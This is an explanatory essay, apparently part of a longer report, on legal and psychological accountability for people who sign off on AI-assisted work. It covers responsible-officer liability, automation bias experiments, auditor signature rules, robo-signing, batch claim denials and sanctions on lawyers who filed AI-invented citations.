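An authority judges whether someone was careless by comparing her with a competent person in the same position. If nine in ten engineers study the software before signing, the one who doesn't is plainly careless. If firms stop paying for the study and only one engineer in ten still does it, the others can say that they followed normal practice. Their expected penalty then falls towards zero, and so does the amount they would save by studying. Each engineer who stops studying therefore makes it a little safer for the next one to stop.

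Courts can refuse to accept a whole profession's habits as an excuse, as the Missouri court did in the Hyatt Regency case. But to do so they need expert witnesses who can explain what a proper examination would have found, and there will be fewer of those if nobody has made such an examination for years.

A regulator can slow this decline by setting a written minimum, as North Carolina's engineering board did with its replication rule. An engineer there who cannot reproduce an AI's results unaided breaks the rule, no matter how many colleagues also cannot. The British test of reasonable steps has no such minimum, so its strictness depends more on other managers' usual practice and on how far regulators are willing to depart from that practice.

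### Punishing the officer without proof of fault

American food and drug law goes furthest in dropping the need to prove fault. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, courts can convict a manager of a misdemeanour because the company broke the law and the manager had the authority to prevent it. The Supreme Court established the rule in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. The Court accepted that the law could burden "a person otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

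The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 inspectors found rodents in Baltimore too, and in March 1972 they found that conditions had improved but some food was still contaminated. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", and that after the FDA's letter about Baltimore he had asked the company's chief lawyer, who told him the local vice-president was dealing with it. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and he had to pay a $50 fine for each.

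The Court upheld the conviction. It said managers in this position have a duty to look for violations and, above all, to set up measures that prevent them. The 1970 letter weakened Park's defense because it had warned him that his system of delegation was not working, and mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities.

People often say the doctrine ignores effort, and for the engineer in the example that is nearly right. Studying would lower the chance of a failure, but if the plant failed anyway, her studying would be no defence. The Court left two openings. It said that a responsible share in a violation implies some blameworthiness, and Justice Stewart, who dissented over the jury instructions, read the majority as describing negligence. It also said that the law does not demand what is "objectively impossible", so a manager can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation.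 The Court thought it might be impossible for a president to control daily conditions in 874 shops, but not to keep rodents out of 16 warehouses. By the same reasoning, a manager who says that nobody could have understood an AI-designed system would have to explain why he could not have left it off.

Prosecutors have used the doctrine sparingly. The law firm Skadden (2018) reports that cases were rare in the three decades after *Park*. The law allows up to a year in prison, but defendants had typically received probation, according to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011). Losing a career could be the heavier penalty. At the time, three former Purdue Pharma executives who had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the labelling of the painkiller OxyContin were fighting a 12-year exclusion from government business. Shaun Thaxter,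 the former head of the drug maker Indivior, was sentenced to six months in prison, according to Ropes & Gray's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* (2020).

Federal policy has since turned against such cases. The White House's executive order *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (2025) calls criminal offences without a fault requirement "generally disfavored" and tells prosecutors of regulatory crimes to concentrate on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) predicts fewer misdemeanour cases under food and drug law if officials carry out the order as written. The Justice Department has also dissolved the branch that coordinated these prosecutions. Three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics pleaded guilty in 2025 over tests that understated the lead in patients' blood. Two admitted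 an intent to defraud, and the third admitted lying to the FDA. In effect the government is moving from liability without fault towards requiring knowledge.

### Who pays the fine

All these calculations assume that the signatory bears the loss. If her employer or an insurer pays the $500,000, her expected penalty falls to zero and she has no financial reason to study anything. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a study that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors (board members who do not work for the company) had to pay out of their own pockets.

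Insurance can discourage learning even when learning costs nothing. Suppose a firm doesn't know whether its plant is of a safe or a dangerous type, and an insurer charges it $5,000 a year based on the average risk. If the firm investigates, its premium will become either $2,000 or $7,800, with equal odds. These average $4,900, a little less than before, because a firm that knows its risks can choose its precautions better. But a firm that dislikes uncertainty may prefer a sure $5,000 to an even chance of paying $7,800. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble classification risk. They add that some incentive remains because insurers can raise the premiums of customers who have accidents. Their analysis does not cover uninsurable penalties, such as prison or the loss of a licence.

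In Britain, the FCA's *Insurance against financial difficulties* forbids a firm to pay a fine that the FCA has imposed on a present or former employee or director of the firm or an affiliated company. It also forbids any firm to arrange or pay out on insurance against such a fine. The PRA's *Insurance Against Financial Penalties* contains matching rules. Firms may still insure the cost of defending a manager against the FCA, which seems fair, since managers who have done nothing wrong also need lawyers. A generous pay rise two years after the fine would defeat the purpose of the ban, and a regulator might find it hard to tell from an ordinary one.

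### Who agrees to sign

The firm normally chooses the signatory, and it has reasons to choose a lenient one. An engineer who insists on a $60,000 study costs more than one who signs immediately, and she may find something that delays the opening. A similar conflict of interest affected pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

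In a two-year experiment described by 3ie (2019), an organisation that supports evaluations of public programmes, researchers broke the link for some of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some of the reports. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the main results do not separate the effect of the rechecking from the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. Measuring chimney emissions is also easier than judging whether somebody understands a system.

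Heavy penalties can also drive away the people best suited to sign. In the harsher version of the example, with liability for any failure, an engineer who studies the software still faces an expected penalty of $50,000 a year, so she will turn the post down unless it pays at least that much extra. An applicant with only $50,000 in savings cannot lose $5 million. His expected loss is at most $1,000 even if he doesn't study the software, so he can accept a much lower fee, and a firm that takes the cheapest candidate will hire him. A carelessness standard has less of this effect because a careful engineer expects no penalty, provided she trusts the authorities to recognise care.

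### The moral crumple zone

When a person is responsible for an automated system but has little control over it, they can end up absorbing the blame for its failures because they are the nearest human. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology's reputation.

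One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the stall became extreme, and it started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had known of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports mostly blamed the pilots.

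Elish wrote about public blame, not legal liability, although she thinks blame can influence liability. She also found exceptions to the pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. By the time the press blamed the computer, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

A signatory has an advantage over the pilots, because she can refuse before anything goes wrong. The advantage is small if she would lose her job for refusing, or if no amount of study would let her judge the system. In the second case, studying leaves the chance of failure in the model at 2%, so her expected penalty for a failure is the same whether she studies or not. Raising the penalty to $50 million would only make her suffer more if the system failed. An audit could still make her study, but the $60,000 would not make the system any safer.

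AI gives firms new opportunities to create such posts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an AI system, or one every 96 seconds over an eight-hour day. It treats the approvals as evidence that the firm designed its oversight badly, and adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between such a reviewer and the organisation using the AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly criticises AI providers for disclaiming responsibility for the harm their systems do, while the presence of a "human-in-the-loop" shifts liability to users and contractors.

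Lawmakers can limit the damage by punishing the firm as well as the person, so that nobody gains by finding someone to blame. Acme pleaded guilty and its president stood trial, and TSB paid a far larger penalty than its chief information officer did.

### One careful firm, or all of them

A firm may want its engineers to understand what they sign for but be unable to afford it. Suppose two companies bid the same price to run a city's water plant, except that one adds $60,000 for its engineers to study the system. If both systems appear to work, the city takes the cheaper bid, so the careful company must drop the study or lose the contract.

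If the law requires both companies to have an engineer who has studied the software, both must bear the $60,000 cost, and the careful company is no longer at a price disadvantage. It may gain an advantage, since its engineers are already good at the work. Removing the price disadvantage is the main reason to prefer a legal rule to a company's own promise. This works only if the rule also covers foreign competitors selling into the same market.

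The second company can still sign without studying and bid $60,000 lower. If nobody checks, the rule may leave the careful company worse off than before, because it could once advertise that it studied its systems and now its rival holds the same certificate. American officer certification has this weakness, since it binds every listed company but the SEC rarely acts on a careless signature alone. Random audits would cost less than the studies they protect. If the regulator audits one signature in ten at $20,000 per audit, a $2,000 charge on every signature would cover the cost.

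## Do people check more carefully when they are answerable by name?

Most people dislike having to explain a mistake to someone whose opinion matters to them, which could make them check even when a fine is small or unlikely. Psychologists have tested this for decades, and several governments created a test in real firms by requiring auditors to sign in their own names. People often check more when they must answer for their work, but the improvement is usually modest and depends on what they answer for and to whom. In experiments with AI, most of people's uncritical acceptance of its output remained even when they had to answer for their work.

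### Whom people answer to, and for what

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement to someone else. In a typical experiment, researchers tell half the participants that they will have to explain their answers afterwards, then compare the two groups. The threat is a brief, awkward conversation with a stranger, which is much milder than losing a licence.

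*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces errors of judgement, has no effect or makes them worse. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience knows the subject, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people decided than about the outcome.

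Without these conditions, people can avoid thinking carefully. Someone who knows what the audience wants to hear can say it, and someone who has already decided can look for excuses. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a thesis on how managers assess staff, summarises Tetlock's experiments as showing that people who knew their audience's view moved towards it, while people who did not know it thought in a more vigilant and complex way.

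Signatories often work under conditions that discourage careful checking. A lift inspector who knows that the owner wants the building open on Friday is under pressure to sign if she has to explain herself to him. It is better for her to answer to a regulator with no interest in the opening date, but if the regulator contacts her only after an accident, she has already signed and can only defend what she did. Random audits come closer to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend, because she knows before she starts that a competent stranger may ask how she reached her conclusion.

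Knowing their audience can sway professionals too. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and sometimes they favoured information that would be acceptable to the people they felt answerable to.

The inspector may have to explain why the brake failed (outcome accountability) or why she tested it with an empty lift (process accountability). Outcome accountability leaves her free to choose the best method, but it punishes her for bad luck and gives her little reason to record her doubts. Process accountability rewards careful reasoning even when the result is bad, but she may be able to satisfy it with a tidy procedure that would never find a fault. Real regimes mix the two. The PRA investigated TSB's chief information officer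 because of an outcome, the failed move to a new computer system, but fined him for how he had relied on his supplier.

### Effort without knowledge

Accountability can make people try harder, but it does not give them new information. *1993 Outstanding ABO Dissertation* (1993) summarises an accounting dissertation that tested this with two biases. Recency, giving too much weight to the latest information, comes from a lack of effort. The curse of knowledge, difficulty setting aside what one already knows, comes from the information a person has. Making MBA students accountable eliminated their recency bias. Professional auditors did not show this bias even without being made accountable, perhaps because they were used to answering for their work. Accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group.

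An engineer who has to sign for an AI's control software may both make too little effort and understand too little. If she has been too lazy to read the test results, knowing she may have to explain her decision should help. If she has read them and still can't tell why the software closes a valve at a certain pressure, she needs time with the system or someone to teach her, and accountability helps only if it gets her that time or teaching.

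INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) reports that auditors and salespeople both distorted new information to favour whichever option was already leading. Accountability reduced the distortion only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent. This matters for anyone who reads an AI's recommendation before looking at the evidence, because the recommendation is then already the leading option.

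### Pilots, students and automated aids

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, produces two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and a commission error when they follow the machine even though better information contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka counted both in a simple flight simulation with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

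The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students working without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100 overall, compared with 84 for the others. An employer who looked only at the total would keep the aid and might never notice the new errors.

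The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when it was right about 94% of the time. Many still followed it even with the correct reading in front of them, so too much faith in the aid does not explain these results.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick later made some students accountable for their performance in a simulated flight task. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Both kinds of accountability covered the errors the researchers were counting. A rule that held an inspector accountable for finishing on time would not give her a similar reason to check the gauges.

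The result was weaker with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline-style "glass cockpit" pilots through simulated flights and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. A later analysis of the data found that pilots who already felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more. This doesn't show that feeling accountable made them careful, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are also already accountable for their flying at work, where they risk their licences and their lives, so having to justify a simulated flight to researchers probably added little.

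Accountability did help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a small experiment on identifying targets in simulated combat. Some of the 52 students used an aid that was 80% reliable, and others used one that was 60% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. The groups were small, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

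### Current AI, with money at stake

Few experiments threaten people with personal blame while they supervise current AI. Researchers have more often paid participants for being right, which reasonably approximates the threat of a fine but not the embarrassment of having one's name on a failure.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. They were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in writing so that a language model would get them wrong, and the model they used almost always did. In three of the experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining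 cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants hear about the money once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| A reminder before every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminders, and the AI's answer appears unasked | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Having money at stake made people a little more willing to admit ignorance, though the increase was not always statistically significant. In the experiment with reminders, where participants could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers was 16% instead of 11%. People who had no AI got 27% or 28% right. Participants with both the AI and money at stake still gave a wrong answer to about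 three-quarters of the questions. They lost money on average, although they could have avoided any loss by declining to answer every time.

Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the one experiment with money at stake that also measured confidence, it raised the average confidence rating from 30 to 76 when people had no money at stake and from 38 to 74 when they did. This matters for sign-off because an honest signatory refuses to sign only if she notices that she doesn't know enough.

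Marcoccia and colleagues designed the questions to make the AI fail, so their results do not show how often people go wrong in ordinary use. Three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. Participants also had little to examine on the film questions except their own memories, whereas someone signing for a bridge has calculations to check and stands to lose far more than 60 cents.

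Reasoning puzzles are closer to that situation, because a participant can work out the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from a test whose questions have tempting wrong answers, and secretly controlled whether the AI's advice was right. Participants did 25 percentage points better than people who had no AI when the advice was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. They call adopting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

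In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half the participants could earn 20 cents and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. That is the largest improvement in any of these AI experiments, but the same participants got both the money and the feedback, so the money may not be the cause. Few signatories get such feedback, because a badly checked water plant can run well for years.

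Incentives can also make people rely on AI too little. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared no bonus with a fixed bonus and one that varied. On tasks where people did better than the AI, both bonuses made participants rely on it less, as intended. But on tasks where the AI did better, the reliance rate fell from 73% with no bonus to 30% with the fixed bonus and 52% with the varying one. Participants worked harder but rejected more good advice. An engineer who fears for her licence might similarly reject a sound AI design because she would rather defend a familiar one.

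Pay made no consistent difference in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting one was less work than fixing it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation. A sign-off rule can create the same problem, because a signatory who rejects an AI's design often has to find another one, while approving it takes a minute. If so, firms could get more careful checking by making it easier to reject a design.

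### Feeling responsible

The studies so far assume that a person who must answer for a decision also feels responsible for it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested when that is true. In their study, 274 people watched ten short videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In each video something went wrong, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. An AI blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

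Participants left with one option felt less responsible for the crash than those who had two or more. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to what happened. Having six options instead of two made no significant difference. The people with one option had made the best decisions in the earlier videos, because that option was always the right one. They could have rejected it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

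A signatory who can only approve or refuse an AI's finished design is close to this position, particularly if she has nothing better to propose. Faas and colleagues did not threaten anyone with blame, and a questionnaire about a simulated crash cannot show how an engineer would feel about a real one. Still, if the results carry over, a law could make a person answerable without making her feel that the decision was hers. Letting her choose between two workable designs might strengthen her sense of responsibility more than raising her fine would.

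Having to justify their decisions may also change how people cooperate with AI. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources with an AI agent, and half of them expected to explain their strategy afterwards. Those participants shared more, but this does not show that they examined the agent's decisions more closely.

### Auditors who sign their own names

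Unlike participants in an hour-long laboratory study, audit partners (the senior accountants who lead audits) work for months and have careers to protect. Many countries used to let them sign reports with only their firm's name. When a country starts to require a personal signature, researchers can compare audits from before and after the change.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the United Kingdom's rule that the partner in charge of an audit must sign the report. In the rule's first year, abnormal accruals fell significantly. These are profits that a company has recorded but not yet received in cash, beyond what its business would lead one to expect, and large ones can be a sign that managers are making the accounts look better than they should. Companies also became less likely to reach a profit target, and their reported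 profits became more informative to investors. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts. Comparisons with matched American and other European companies mostly gave similar results.

Audit fees rose too. Carcello and Li had expected that an accountable partner might make the audit team do more work (Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reproduces the passage), and higher fees fit that explanation. But partners may also have charged more because they felt at greater personal risk. We can't tell from the fees which explanation is right, and only extra work would improve the audit.

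*Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) detected no substantial change in several measures of audit quality after the Netherlands adopted the same reform. It compared Dutch audits before and after the rule, and also compared them with British audits from before Britain had such a rule. Another British study, *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017), found that more financial analysts began to follow British companies after the rule, relative to companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands. That suggests outsiders valued the signature, but they could have done so even if it did not change the audits.

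The United States chose a weaker measure, requiring audit firms to report the partner's name on a public form but not requiring the partner to sign the audit report personally. Its audit regulator believed that publishing the names would make partners more accountable and eventually improve audits, according to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*. A 2019 study of the change by Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no clear effect on audits.

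The form of the rule may explain part of the difference, since a partner probably thinks harder about signing the report itself than about being named in a regulator's database. Timing may also matter. The British rule took effect around the 2008 financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, and comparisons with foreign companies remove that influence only if the crisis affected every country alike. Accruals are a rough measure of audit quality, so a small improvement among the Dutch firms could go unnoticed.

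Partners in all three countries already answered to their firms, their clients and a regulator before the rules changed, so a signature could add only a little accountability. It might add more where nobody is personally accountable, as with most software, but the audit studies cannot test that.

A signature could also work more simply, by reminding people to be honest as they sign. In a well-known paper, researchers reported that people answer more truthfully if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Later experiments failed to reproduce the effect. In 2021 the journal retracted the paper, after other researchers found that someone had fabricated its data from a car insurer. If a sign-off rule changes behaviour, the cause is more likely to be what signatories expect to happen afterwards than the act of signing.

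### Tasks small enough to check

Nearly all the experimenters counted errors, or measured effort by how often people looked at a gauge or asked the AI. Participants could do well on these measures without understanding much. A student who sees the aid announce a fault can check the gauge in a second without knowing what it measures or how the aid works. Even the puzzles were simple enough for one person to understand in full. Faas and colleagues did ask about knowledge, but only about how much people felt they had known.

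Audits are too large for one person to check, so they more closely resemble the systems that AI now designs. But researchers studied the published accounts and the fees, and neither shows what the partner understood. A partner worried about her name could have improved the audit by sending two more accountants to the warehouse, without learning any more about the company herself. That would make the claim "I ran a sound process" more reliable, but not the claim "I understand how this works."

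Researchers could test understanding more directly by repeating the planted-error experiment of Oertel and colleagues on AI-assisted code. They could tell half the programmers in advance that each would have to explain the code, under their own name, to an expert who might ask about any part of it. If those programmers found more of the planted errors and could explain why the code worked, accountability would have improved their understanding as well as their effort. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on a system too large to read in an afternoon.

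## When have named people signed without checking?

Most experiments give participants a task small enough to check, but at work people can receive more documents in a day than anyone could examine. This happened to bank employees who swore to foreclosure documents and to doctors who rejected insurance claims. Lawyers who draft with AI face a milder version of the problem, because the software can add citations to a brief faster than they can read the cases. The law expected signers in all three jobs to use their own knowledge or judgement.

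### Foreclosure affidavits

Nearly half of American states make a lender go to court before it can take a borrower's house. To win without a trial, the lender usually files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee with personal knowledge of the loan says what the borrower owes. Many homeowners never respond, so the judge may have little other evidence.

Jeffrey Stephan led the team that processed foreclosure documents at GMAC Mortgage, part of the company that became Ally Financial. He was supposed to review 10,000 cases a month, but he admitted under oath that he never read the paperwork, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. Even working on nothing else for eight hours a day, he would have had about one minute per case. The blog Musings of a Passing Stranger (2010), which quoted his testimony, pointed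 out that his routine did not break GMAC's own policy.

A lawyer in Florida had questioned Stephan under oath in December 2009, but the practice continued. Thomas Cox, a lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine, wanted to press him much harder and questioned him the following June. Cox then told the court that Stephan lacked both the personal knowledge he swore to and the custody of the loan documents he claimed. emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?* reports that GMAC spent more on legal fees in the case than the house was worth. Ally halted evictions in 23 states that autumn. Margery Golant, a foreclosure lawyer in Florida, told HousingWire that all the mortgage companies did the same thing, using employees or contractors whom lawyers called robo-signers.

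GMAC called the robo-signing a procedural error. Its statement, reproduced in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, said that an internal review had found no factual misstatements about loan balances, missed payments or the validity of the loan and mortgage documents. If that was right, a clerk who read every file would mostly have confirmed what was already in the computer, and a manager could easily have thought the reading a waste of money. But GMAC was judging its own records, and emptywheel describes mistakes GMAC made in the Maine case even after the court had started looking closely.

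The banks paid far more than the people who signed. In 2012 Ally and four other large mortgage companies reached a settlement with the federal government and 49 states worth about $25 billion, most of it in help for borrowers. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Stephan, although the case would have been unusually simple. He signed an affidavit saying he had personal knowledge when he knew he didn't, so prosecutors would not have had to prove that any figure was wrong. The best-known prison sentence went to a manager, Lorraine Brown, who ran a document company called DocX. She received five years in 2013 for a scheme that produced more than a million fraudulently signed mortgage papers.

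### Insurance claims rejected in batches

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a patient's file before the insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, described how Cigna's doctors used a system called PXDX for these reviews. An algorithm flagged tests and treatments that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor then signed off the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor, quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, said "We literally click and submit" and that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

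Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica obtained. That comes to about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused about 60,000 claims in a single month, which would have taken about 20 hours at the average speed.

Cigna replied that it uses the technology to check that doctors' offices have submitted the right codes for common, inexpensive procedures, so that it can pay them faster. It added that the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. But the patient can still get the bill, and checking a code is different from judging whether a treatment was necessary. If Cigna refuses a claim on grounds of medical necessity, the law requires the doctor's opinion about that patient, which nobody can form in 1.2 seconds.

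Wrong refusals seldom come to light. Insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. Former employees told Rucker and colleagues that Cigna knew many patients would pay rather than appeal. ProPublica reported a letter in which the chair of a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents. The letter noted that patients on the company's Medicare Advantage plans, a form of insurance for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance and won about 80% of the time. The Medicare Advantage figures concern a different kind of refusal, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for PXDX could be much lower.

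Cigna members in California sued, alleging that the company had failed to give their claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, The Hospitalist reported. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI but allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The clinician must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The act sets no minimum review time and no limit on the number of cases per doctor, so an insurer could still give one doctor more refusals than she can read. An investigator could at least ask her whether she had considered the patient's history.

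### Rule 11 and the first invented cases

Stephan and the Cigna doctors worked within a process their employers had built. Lawyers who file invented citations have usually decided for themselves to skip the checking, which a specific rule already forbade.

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, traces how the rule's fault standard has changed. From 1938 courts punished only bad faith, and for about forty years they hardly punished anyone. In 1983 the Supreme Court introduced an objective test of reasonableness and required judges to punish every violation. Critics complained that this discouraged lawyers from making new legal arguments, so in 1993 the Court made punishment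 optional and limited it to what would deter a repeat.

The 1993 version also gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper after the other side complains, and a lawyer who does so can't be punished under the rule. A judge who raises the problem without a complaint doesn't have to allow this time, but several appeals courts then require something close to bad faith before punishing a lawyer. Judges have started most of the AI cases themselves, so a merely careless lawyer may go unpunished in the areas those appeals courts cover.

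The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their firm's legal research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Steven Schwartz did the research, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned these decisions, the lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

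In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what he called "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements after the problem came up. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had naively hoped at the time that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

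### How lawyers explained it

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that early offenders often said they had not known AI could invent a case, or had mistaken the chatbot for a legal database. That excuse is less convincing now that bar associations have told lawyers to learn a tool's limits before using it. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes one judge's ruling: "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse".

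Some lawyers trusted a product because of the company that sold it. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a lawyer argued that he relied in good faith on the AI tool of LexisNexis, a long-established legal publisher. The court said this was no excuse. Such tools look up real cases before they answer, but the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which they still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court was reviewing filings whose author admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

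Others said they had no time, an explanation that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found in several cases (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). A lawyer in the New York trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases did not exist, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). This is a form of automation bias, since he accepted one machine's output because another had approved it.

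In a few cases, lawyers have put their names to court papers they had checked barely or not at all. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York lawyer who let other people file papers through his court account, including some he had not written, read or authorised. One still contained an AI tool's introduction to its revised draft. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a local lawyer in Delaware accepted responsibility for errors in a brief he said he had received at the last minute. The judge fined two other lawyers but not him. These lawyers resemble an engineer who stamps a stranger's drawings, except that a court discovered what they had done within months.

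### What the penalties have been

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded it on 12 October 2026 and analysed the American entries. Of the 587 that involved a lawyer, 158 recorded a sum of money. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees, and the fee awards are usually larger. In the federal cases that Rodriguez collected, fines ranged from $250 to $7,500, while one fee award was $85,567.75.

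The penalties have gone beyond fines. AFP describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course about AI. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. An Illinois court ordered a firm to pay $50,000 and one of its lawyers to pay another $10,000, according to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. In *Flycatcher* the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client, so the client lost the case without a trial. Eight months later the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59.

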